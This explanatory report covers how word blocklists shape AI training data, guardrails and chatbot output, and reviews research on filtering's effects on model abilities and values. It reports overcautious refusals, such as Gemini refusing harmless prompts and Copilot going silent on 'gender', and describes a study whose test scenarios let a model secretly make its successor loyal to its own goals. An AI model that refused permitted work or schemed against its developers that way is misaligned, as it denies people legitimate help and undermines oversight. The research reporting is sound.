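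The team deliberately made the test hard by picking tweets that one of the five models, Detoxify, already scored as highly toxic, so Detoxify's errors there are not typical of its errors on the web. The chatbot models are also several generations old, and a current one might do much better. That would help guardrails more than pretraining filters, which have to process billions of pages. For those, developers tend to use small classifiers that need little compute, often of a kind that barely uses word order. Later stages of training may add their own bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research that found that the models that score a chatbot's answers during training often give higher scores to White Mainstream English than to AAE.

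Replacing a word list with a classifier reduces the amount of text lost more reliably than it reduces the disparity between women and men. The classifiers in the 2024 web samples removed a fraction of what the Shutterstock list did, so a developer worried about losing medical pages or court reports would gain a good deal by switching. But two of the three treated women and men more unequally than the list did. Only Perspective came close to treating them equally, and it flagged just 459 sentences, compared with 2,649 for Dolma's classifier. The choice of classifier also matters because classifiers flag different sentences. For example, profanity-check flagged only about 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

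## Which words are blocked when a model answers?

Developers can also apply a blocklist to a conversation before the model reads the prompt, while it writes its answer, or after it finishes. Users see something different in each case.

### Where a program can stop a word

The simplest program searches the prompt for listed words and refuses it if it finds one. The model never runs on a refused prompt, so blocking it takes almost no computation. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a reference manual for developers who build on Google's models, lists a match on a "terminology blocklist" as a reason for blocking a prompt. The developer's app receives a reason code instead of an answer. The developer chooses what the user sees, which may be an explanation, a vague refusal or an empty box.

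A program can also forbid a word while the model is writing. A model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

The program running the model forbids a token by setting that token's score to minus infinity. The token's probability becomes zero, and the other probabilities rise in proportion. Suppose a model gives "damn" a 50% chance of coming next, "very" 30% and "quite" 20%. With "damn" forbidden, "very" rises to 60% and "quite" to 40%. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, has included code that forbids tokens this way.

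Many words take more than one token. T5, for example, splits "sex" into "s" and "ex". Forbidding "s" everywhere would severely limit what the model can write, so the program has to forbid "ex" only when the model has just written "s". Depending on how a model splits its words, the same rule might also block "sextet", another example of the Scunthorpe problem.

When a blocklist stops a model from writing a word, the model uses another one and the text still reads fluently, so the answer shows no trace of the block. This is harmless if the blocked word is a swearword, but sometimes the blocked word is the right answer. A model that cannot write "swastika" might call the symbol on the Nazi flag a cross, and the user would assume the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

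The last option is to check what the model has written, then discard it, cut it short or blank out the word. Google Cloud has a code for this too, separate from its codes for safety violations, copyright and personal information. It means the model stopped "because the content contains forbidden terms". When a filter blocks an answer, the app receives a reason code but no text.

### Why a silent stop looks like a fault

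Web services attach a status number to each response, and 200 normally means success. According to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google's server still returns a 200 when it blocks a request. The reason for the block appears only in the accompanying data. If the app's developer didn't write code to check for it, the app will treat the empty answer as a normal one, and the user will probably suspect the internet connection.

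Repeating the request can help show whether a blocklist or a fault stopped an answer, since most faults go away. This works fairly well for a list that checks prompts, because the same prompt always gets the same result. It works less well for a list that checks answers, because models usually vary their wording between attempts. A listed word may appear in one answer and not in the next, so the block can look like an intermittent fault.

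Even a developer who receives the reason code may not be able to do much with it. In another thread, *finishReason `BLOCKLIST`?*, a user kept getting the code for forbidden terms while transcribing legal documents on sensitive matters with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had already turned off every safety setting that Google let them change. They asked whether they could read the list anywhere, and the reply didn't point to one. The documents were much like the court reports that C4's word list had removed.

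### GitHub Copilot's 1,170 words

GitHub Copilot suggests computer code as a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it carried a list of 1,170 words and worked out what they were. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which are codes calculated from the words and hard to reverse. A program can check a word against such a list by calculating its hash and looking for a match, so it doesn't need a readable copy. Hashing is a reasonable choice because few companies want to ship customers a file of slurs, but it also prevented customers from seeing what was on the list.

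Copilot checked both what the programmer typed and what the model suggested against its blocklist. Many of the entries were offensive terms, but *Banned*, NYU's summary of the finding, also names "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", which are not insults in themselves. Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries looked intended more to avoid embarrassment than to shield anyone from offensive text. He doubted that regulation was behind the list and suggested that, altruism aside, no company wants to be the subject of the next viral thread about AI. The entries fit this explanation well, but it is an outsider's guess.

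Programmers later ran into the filter, or something like it, in ordinary work. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's site, a user reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files that contained "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. Someone in the fashion industry replied that age and gender were basic to their data and had nothing to do with politics. None of the replies is recognisably from GitHub. Elsewhere, programmers complained that Copilot stopped at "trans", their abbreviation for "transaction".

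A silent filter is especially hard to notice in an autocomplete tool. The tool often has nothing to suggest, so a programmer who gets no suggestion has no reason to suspect a blocklist. Some users later reported that Copilot's chat window would write code about gender, while others replied that the autocomplete still failed. Both could be right, because these are separate features and may have separate filters. It isn't clear whether any of the 1,170 words still stops Copilot in late 2026.

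### Apple's filter files

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features in Apple's phones and computers. Its filter files became public in 2025. One of the text-matching rules in those files rejected the word "dyke".

The word is a slur for a lesbian, but many lesbians also use it for themselves, as in the Dyke Marches held in several cities. In British spelling, it can also mean a sea wall. A pattern of this kind treats all three uses the same, so a tool that applied it could fail on an email about a march or a report on flood defences. Critics made the same objection to "twink" on the Shutterstock list.

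In an account of its 2025 models, Apple says that it filters "profanity and unsafe material" out of the training data. This filtering affects what the models learn and doesn't explain why any entry is in the output filters. It is unknown whether Apple still uses the pattern.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot would not answer prompts containing the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, any such prompt produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. The same thing happened with "Jonathan Zittrain" and "Jonathan Turley", both American law professors. Users soon found the same problem with the names of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, David Faber, a television news anchor, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert.

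Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the failures to a fixed filter that checked the model's output on its way to the user. The evidence for that is good. The names caused no trouble in the version of the service that OpenAI sells to developers, so the model itself could write them. ChatGPT also failed when a user gave it "David Mayer" spelled backwards and asked it to read the letters from right to left, so that the name would appear only in the answer.

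The reasons are less certain, though Hood's case has the clearest history. ChatGPT had told people that he was among those found guilty in a bribery case involving the company Note Printing Australia. His lawyers said he was the one who had reported the bribes, and Fortune (2023) quotes one of them calling a possible defamation claim a potential landmark. According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT was failing on his name altogether.

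Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. He told 404 Media that he hadn't sued and that nobody had contacted him about it. Scorza had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI dealt with the request by blocking his name. Zittrain had made no complaint or request, and nobody could explain why Faber's name was blocked.

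Legal caution is a plausible but imperfect explanation for most of these names, since ChatGPT could discuss Mark Walters, who actually sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, without any trouble. Techdirt objected that Ars Technica knew no better than anyone else why OpenAI had blocked the names. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter plainly exists to stop ChatGPT from making up facts about people. That seems right for Hood but remains a guess for Zittrain and Faber.

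OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it unblocked the name within about a week of the first reports. About the other names, a spokesman told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy", and that the company didn't comment on individual cases (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). When the newspaper asked, ChatGPT replied that it could normally mention any name. A model can't observe a filter that runs after it, so its account of why it stopped is weak evidence of the cause.

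One David Mayer was a theatre professor in Manchester whose name a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used as an alias. The professor's family said this caused him trouble with travel and bank transfers until he died in 2023. OpenAI wouldn't say whether ChatGPT's block on the name was connected to his case. Whatever the reason for it, the block affects other people with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. It also points out that anyone who puts a blocked name on a web page might stop ChatGPT from reading that page.

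ChatGPT still blocked the other five names in early December 2024. An article by the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) implies that Turley's was still blocked in April 2025. The status of the five names since then is unclear.

### Three cases from 2026

OpenAI published the code of Codex, its programming assistant, and readers found an instruction for the model GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* lists the other forbidden creatures as gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

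OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors about creatures while training ChatGPT to adopt a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the metaphors then spread to answers that didn't use the personality. OpenAI removed the faulty score and filtered creature words out of later training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added the instruction as a stopgap. It also published a command for switching the instruction off.

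An instruction is less strict than the methods described above. The model reads it along with the rest of its input and may not follow it, whereas a token with zero probability can't appear. But OpenAI compiled the words for a specific problem and did some checking. It left out "frog" because most of the uses it found were legitimate.

A fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, cost some users money. Claude Code sends the model some information about a user's project. pickles.news' *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* reports that the text "HERMES.md" in a project's history triggered an error message saying the user had run out of extra usage, even when the prompt was only "say hello". It also reports a similar problem with "OpenClaw", the name of an outside agent tool, though several users couldn't reproduce that one. A member of the Claude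 Code team, posting as trq_, called the fault a bug and promised everyone affected a full refund and credits worth a month's subscription.

The check was probably there to detect outside tools running on an ordinary subscription. These tools can use far more computing power than a person typing, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved them to a separate monthly credit in May 2026. If so, the motive was cost, not an objection to the words themselves. The error message still gave users the wrong cause.

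Evidence of a blocklist is much weaker for Google's Gemini app. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an update in late August made the app refuse harmless fiction and role-play. One user said the app flagged a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple formatting system, as a security risk. The app's rating fell from 4.66 stars to 3.86 in the reviews that followed, while Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Nobody has produced a list of blocked words. Users believe the filter reacts to single words, but a classifier that gives certain words too much weight would lead to the same complaints.

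### What the lists are for

Companies rarely state why they block particular words, so the entries are often the best evidence of motive. Blocking slurs is equally consistent with protecting users, who may not want a writing tool to produce them, and with protecting the company from embarrassing screenshots. Companies probably block "Palestine" and "liberal" to avoid embarrassment, because no user is safer when an autocomplete tool stops making suggestions at the word "liberal".

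Some entries are the names of particular people, blocked to reduce legal risk rather than to prevent offence. Blocking a name does protect that person from invented crimes, so OpenAI's privacy explanation has some merit. But the block on "Brian Hood" also stopped true statements, including the fact that he had reported the bribery. The block didn't apply to the developers' version of the service, which suggests that OpenAI was mainly concerned about its own chatbot's public output.

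Checking an answer against a list of a thousand entries takes negligible computing compared with writing the answer. Lists are also predictable, which matters most for a legal promise. OpenAI had undertaken to stop ChatGPT from repeating a falsehood about Hood, and a filter on the name can very nearly guarantee that, while no known training method could. Lists are quick to change, too. OpenAI could reduce GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins without retraining the model, and it could unblock "David Mayer" in days.

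That speed depends on someone noticing. OpenAI quickly unblocked "David Mayer" after the name became a public joke, but "Brian Hood" stayed blocked for about a year and a half with little attention. Techdirt accepts that blocking names may be the cheapest way to deal with legal threats, but argues that it can't last, and that people who publish a chatbot's inventions without checking them should be liable. The claim that it can't last is the stronger of the two, because every complaint OpenAI settles this way adds a name to the list, and most names belong to more than one person.

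## What does the removal do to a model's abilities and values?

Critics of blocklists claim that a model trained on little African American English (AAE), or on few pages about gay people's lives, will handle such writing worse. They also claim that filtering affects a model's values, meaning what the model favours, condemns or treats as normal in its answers. Researchers have tested the first claim several times by training models on different text and comparing them. Those tests don't settle the second claim, because how well a model predicts a dialect doesn't determine whether it insults the dialect's speakers.

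### How well a model predicts minority writing

The usual measure of how well a model handles a kind of text is perplexity. The researcher feeds the model a real passage and records the probability, p, that it gave to each token before seeing it:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p over all tokens)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss. Adding 0.7 to the loss doubles the perplexity.

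Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of making GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, less offensive. The first was to train it further on harmless comments. The second and third steered its choice of words, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a second, smaller language model. The fourth had it write ten continuations and kept the least toxic one. They tested each method on harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) and on the same messages in white-aligned English.

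Steering with the classifier raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Steering with the second model widened the gap between the dialects. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned tweets. Under strong steering it was almost 400 times as high, but by then the model was badly damaged. At the method's default strength, perplexity became nearly infinite, so the team used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison.

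Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with GPT-2's. The detoxified models wrote worse continuations when the tweet was in African American English (AAE), and their main fault was that they tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues removed nothing from the pretraining corpus. All four methods relied on the same labelled comments, in which AAE and mentions of minorities were too often labelled "toxic". They say this happened because labellers unfamiliar with the dialect mistook it for abuse, and because real abuse often mentions minorities. The experiment therefore shows what biased labels can do to a finished model, and is only indirect evidence about the effect of a word list at the start of training.

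*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind paper from the same year, comes closer to answering this question. Its team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective, a toxicity classifier, had scored above a threshold. The mildest filter kept 85% of the documents and the strictest kept 22%. Each model then continued a set of harmless openings, 25 times each. The model trained on unfiltered data produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the openings, and the model trained on the most heavily filtered data did so for 17%.

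The strictest filter made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Loss rose by 0.17 on the documents with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores, raising perplexity by about 19%. On those with the highest scores, loss rose by 0.9, multiplying perplexity by about 2.5.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also compares how filtering affects a model's predictions of text about or by different groups of people. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). Filtering increased the loss for both, but more for sentences about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss increased most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which had been easier to predict than those about European Americans. Tweets in African-American English already had about twice the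 perplexity of white-aligned tweets, and filtering widened the gap.

These results support the first claim, with some reservations. C4 had already been filtered with the Shutterstock list, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a classifier to a word list. Even the mildest classifier filter removed about twice the share of pages that the list had. A weaker model might also lose more performance on unusual text, regardless of why it is weaker. A comparison model trained after removing random documents would have shown how much of the gap this explains.

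The filtering also benefited AAE speakers. It lowered the average toxicity of the models' continuations of AAE tweets, as rated by people, from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The samples were small, but a developer could reasonably accept some loss of fluency in exchange for fewer insults.

### The Shutterstock list tested on its own

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the word list that Google used for C4. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the text. For the filtering tests, they started with a version of C4 made without the list, then applied either the list or Perspective at several thresholds.

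The team measured how well a model recognised toxic text and how much toxic text it produced. To test recognition, they trained the model further on posts that people had labelled, then tested it on new ones. The score is the chance that the model rates a random toxic post above a random harmless one. To test production, they gave the model the openings of sentences and used Perspective to score what it wrote. The table shows the average change in each result compared with the unfiltered model.

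| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Shutterstock list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Reverse filter, removing the least toxic text | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The list removed 21% of the text, the same share Dodge and colleagues found when they counted tokens. It reduced the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 41.8% to 31.8%. It also lowered the score on the hardest recognition test from 84.2 to 81.8. The effects were similar on the Pile, a corpus with many more books and scientific papers, where the list cut toxic output by 28% and recognition by 1.6%.

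The best evidence in the list's favour is that it reduced toxic output by about a quarter and made the model only slightly worse at spotting abuse. That loss still matters to a website that wants to use a model as a moderator, because it persisted after Longpre and colleagues had trained every model on labelled examples of abuse. For moderation, they recommend the reverse filter, which keeps the toxic pages and removes the least toxic ones.

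The Perspective classifier seems to offer a better trade-off than the blocklist. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed slightly more text than the blocklist, reduced recognition by the same amount and cut toxic output by 35%. But Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the results, which gives it an advantage over any other filter.

Perspective's scores are also unreliable for detoxified models. The DeepMind team looked at the text from their most heavily filtered model that Perspective scored above 0.5, and found that 30.2% of it contained the word "gay". People considered most of the highest-scoring text harmless. A model that simply mentioned gay people less often would therefore appear less toxic. This could explain some of the improvement in the table for both the list and the classifier.

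Neither measurement is strong evidence about a model's values. A model that swears less may still give the same advice to the parents of a gay teenager, and failing to recognise an insult doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it.

### Could toxic text make a model easier to correct?

Developers train chatbots further before releasing them, so a model's behaviour straight after pretraining matters less than its behaviour at release. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. They trained models with a billion parameters on the same amount of C4 text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for its abuse, and trained each version twice.

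The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. The figures are toxicity scores from 0 to 100, again from Perspective, for the models' continuations of prompts about minorities.

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
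| Further training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Before any correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every kind of correction, it was the less toxic of the two, although the difference was small for further training on good answers. The difference was largest for steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes those numbers away from the toxic side while the model writes.

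Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. The team measures how far a concept i overlaps with others by its entanglement:

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

Here v is a vector of length 1 that gives a concept's direction. If the value is close to 1, pushing the model away from concept i also disturbs concept j. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a pattern that appeared rarely in training was more entangled than the rest, and it became less entangled as the team added examples of it. Similarly, a model trained on few examples of abuse may have no direction for abuse that is separate from other concepts, so a correction could also disturb other abilities.

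The evidence from the larger models fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly. Simple classifiers using the models' internal numbers were, on average, about one percentage point more accurate at detecting toxic text after training with 4chan than without. Strong steering brought the 4chan model's score down to 2.6, compared with 19.8 for the other model, but left the 4chan model with about 40% higher perplexity on ordinary text.

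The benefit peaked at around 10% and then shrank, and Li and colleagues warn that developers would have to find the right amount for their own models. The experiment is good evidence that less toxic text doesn't always make a safer chatbot. It can't show what restoring the pages removed by the Shutterstock list would do, because those pages include court reports and breastfeeding advice, which have little in common with 4chan.

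### Removing a subject without removing the page

C4's rule discarded a whole page because of one word, which caused much of the collateral removal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A small classifier labeled each token as medical or not using the words on both sides of it, so it could treat "virus" differently on a page about influenza and a page about computer security.

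The study tested two versions of token filtering. In one, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them in the input. For the same loss of medical knowledge, both versions preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology than removing whole documents did.

The largest model trained with placeholders was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. The fraction was about 1/30 when whole documents were removed instead. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects. When asked about health, they often wrote fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

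The removal method also affected how well the models learned from later training. Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused anything else. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

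This seems to conflict with the finding that models need toxic text to learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford suggest that the two tasks are different. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so the model has to recognize how someone is using them. In support of this, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

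An obscenity list is much cruder than this classifier. It removes some pages on breastfeeding or contraception and leaves others, and models can learn a good deal from what remains. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from the few French phrases in a corpus of English documents. So a model trained after 42% of pages labelled AAE are removed could lose much less than 42% of its ability with the dialect, and nobody can calculate the loss from the removal rate alone.

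A model can keep much of an ability even after material on it is removed from the training text. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training text of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which the model could still learn from other text. Filters have done more damage to knowledge that depends on particular facts, as in O'Brien and colleagues' work on biological threats.

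### From a list to a model's values

A blocklist can shape a chatbot's values only if removing text from the corpus changes the pretrained model and that change survives further training. The change then has to show up in the chatbot's answers, which also depend on the prompt, the company's instructions and any guardrails. There is strong evidence that blocklists change the corpus, but the evidence gets weaker for the later steps.

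Counts of removed pages show how much blocklists took out of C4 and other open corpora, which is the first step in working out how the removal affects a model. Most commercial models can't be studied this way, because the companies don't publish their filters.

There is also good evidence that training text can change a model's opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further pretrained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news or Reddit posts from the political left or right. The models' responses to statements from a political questionnaire generally shifted toward the politics of that text.

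The shift also affected how well the models detected hate speech. Those trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting it against groups such as Black and LGBTQ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people and men. But Feng and colleagues further trained existing models on text chosen for its politics, whereas a word list removes pages because of the words they contain, and those pages may not lean in any one direction.

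### A blocklist that changed a model's choices

The closest test of how a blocklist affects a model's conduct is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether models behave badly partly because their training text includes so many stories and articles in which AI behaves badly. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and used a blocklist to filter the text for one of them. The first stage of the list targeted general discussion of AI, and the second targeted unfriendly non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text. The team repeated other documents to fill the gap, so both models trained on the same amount of text.

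They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, telling it that it was an AI assistant and offering it two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from the people checking. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning it goes against what the developers intend. The scenarios came from two sets of sources, articles and textbooks. The table shows how often each model made the misaligned choice.

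| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered with the blocklist | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% invented text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% invented text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The team showed the two options in both orders, so a model that chose at random would score 50%. The unfiltered model scored not far from that, while the filtered model chose the better option about twice as often as the worse one on the first set. After further training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven tests of general ability, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model, so the filter reduced general ability only slightly.

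This is evidence that a blocklist can change what a model prefers, at least when the model chooses between written options. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because of the cost, so chance may explain some of the difference. The models were also too weak to be tested on realistic tasks, and picking the better of two options is much easier than behaving well during a long piece of work. The filtered model may not have learned why anyone would choose the worse option.

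The result doesn't carry over easily to the Shutterstock list. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI and then asked about AI. For an obscenity list, the equivalent questions would be about sex, gay people or reclaimed slurs, and even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. The list removed pornography and hate speech that mention gay people, along with news about their weddings. Removing the pornography and hate speech might improve how a model portrays gay people, but removing the news might make it worse. Dodge and colleagues judged about a third of the removed pages with "gay" to be harmless, which isn't enough to tell which effect would be larger.

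The experiment also suggests that adding good text can do more than removing bad text. The model trained with 1% invented stories about well-behaved AI did far better than the one trained after the team removed 9% of the text. If attitudes to people work in a similar way, the amount of good writing about a group in the corpus may matter more than the blocklist, though nobody has tested this with the same method.

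### What survives further training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Some effects of the pretraining text survived this training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option in 9% of the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

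Another effect reversed with further training. The model that had read extra text about AI behaving badly did worst of the four on the article scenarios before that training, but better than the unfiltered model afterwards. Li and colleagues saw much the same with 4chan text. So even a clear change in a pretrained model isn't enough to predict what the finished chatbot will do.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle and colleagues, 2025) examined bias against transgender and non-binary people in models before and after training on people's preferences between answers. The training could preserve or even amplify biases already in the pretrained model, including stigmatising language and language that denies people's gender. Common bias tests missed these harms, partly because they cover only women and men. The study did not change the pretraining text, so it shows that a bias can survive further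 training but does not show that filtering caused it.

Other filters apply at the last step, between the trained model and the answer. Stranisci and colleagues found that two modern guardrails flagged much of the same text as the Shutterstock list. If a chatbot never uses a reclaimed slur, a user can't tell whether the model seldom saw the word in training, whether it learned to avoid it later, or whether a guardrail blocked the answer.

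### Transgender people in 94% of answers

An investigation from October 2026 shows how hard it is to work backwards from chatbots' answers. Parsons (2026) describes it in *Revealed*, an article for the British LGBTQ newsletter QueerAF. Parsons and Chloe Turner, who researches disinformation about transgender people at Goldsmiths in London, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 168 questions based on a survey of the newsletter's readers. The questions covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. Of the 504 answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term. From this, Parsons concludes that the chatbots present trans people as a legal or medical issue.

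Turner argues that the chatbots' answers sound neutral but present trans life as a matter for courts and clinics to decide, and leave out what trans people know about themselves. When asked why some people are transgender, all three chatbots listed possible causes, beginning with biological ones. Her criticism is worth taking seriously because an answer like this can be accurate and still leave out most of what a trans person might say about their own life.

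The 94% figure is weak support for that argument, because an answer counts if it contains a single term, just as C4 removed a page for a single word. An answer that mentions the National Health Service once counts as much as one entirely about diagnosis. If one word in 107 is a legal or medical term, and the words are independent of each other, a 300-word answer has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

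Some of the questions also called for such terms. A useful answer about healthcare will mention doctors, and one about British policy will probably mention the Equality Act. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for similar questions about another group, such as pregnant women or gay men. Counting only the answers in which law or medicine was the main subject would come closer to measuring what Turner describes.

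Even a better figure would not show that a blocklist was responsible. Parsons offers a simpler explanation, that the models repeat common narratives from the British media. Much of the British news coverage of trans people has been about court rulings and medical reviews, so a model trained on unfiltered coverage could answer the same way. Further training could also make a chatbot favor official sources on disputed subjects, since these are easier to defend if someone complains.

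An obscenity list could have the opposite effect. The Shutterstock list removes personal accounts that mention sex, but also medical pages that name parts of the body and legal pages about sex discrimination. We can't tell whether it makes a model's answers about trans people more or less clinical without knowing how much of each it removes. We also don't know whether the makers of these three chatbots used that list or a similar one.

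### The experiment that would settle it

The claim that the Shutterstock list made models more biased against gay or Black people is plausible but untested, because none of these studies changes only an obscenity list and then measures the model's values. Longpre and colleagues changed only the list but measured toxic language rather than values. Tice and colleagues measured something closer to values, but their list covered a different subject.

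A direct test would be straightforward, because both versions of C4 are public. Researchers could train four versions of the same model on equal amounts of text:

| Version | Training text | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C4 with the list applied | The list's full effect, against version 2 |
| 2 | C4 without the list | The starting point |
| 3 | C4 without the list, minus random pages of similar length | Whether losing any long pages has the same effect |
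| 4 | C4 with the list applied, plus the harmless pages it removed | What collateral removal alone does, against version 1 |

Version 4 needs people, or a classifier they have checked, to sort the removed pages into harmful and harmless. Each version also needs several training runs, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

The researchers would then ask every model matched questions that differ only in the people they concern. For example, a parent might ask how to welcome a son's new boyfriend in one version and his new girlfriend in the other. Readers who don't know which model wrote an answer would judge whether it treats the relationship as ordinary, as a problem or as a matter for a doctor. The researchers would also use separate questions to compare each model's comprehension of AAE and standard English, so that they don't mistake poor comprehension for prejudice.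 They would repeat all these tests after giving every model the same further training.

The computing time needed depends on the size of the model. Li and colleagues trained each of their small models in at most 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 192 chip-hours. At that rate, three runs of each of the four versions would take about 2,300 chip-hours, which a university could afford. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 chip-hours for a single model, so the same twelve runs would take 240,000. The small experiment might well find no difference, since models of that size give poor advice to everyone. If versions 1 and 4 did differ, and the difference lasted through further training, it would be the first direct evidence that losing the harmless pages on the blocklist had changed a model's values.

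## Who reviews a list, and who must disclose it?

The word "twink" is on the Shutterstock list, and a page could be removed from C4 for containing it. Several people proposed, adopted or inherited that entry before a chatbot trained on C4 was in use, and each could have objected to it, though few had a reason to.

### One word's path to a chatbot

A Shutterstock employee or an outside contributor proposed the word. The list is public, so any reader could have asked the company to remove the word. But while the list only governed search suggestions, a bad entry made customers type a few more characters, and people had little reason to object.

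Google's engineers adopted the whole list in 2019, so nobody had to defend including "twink". Google's lawyers had to approve the corpus, which makes them the only known reviewers, but wrongly discarding a page creates hardly any legal risk. The T5 team named the list in a footnote. The best-known objection to the entry, from Bender, Gebru and colleagues, came in 2021, after Google had trained T5 and released the code for C4.

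A company that trains a new model on C4, as Meta did with Llama, is in the best position to reverse the decision to apply the blocklist. It can use the Allen Institute's version without the list, if someone on the team knows the list exists and thinks the pages it removed are worth having.

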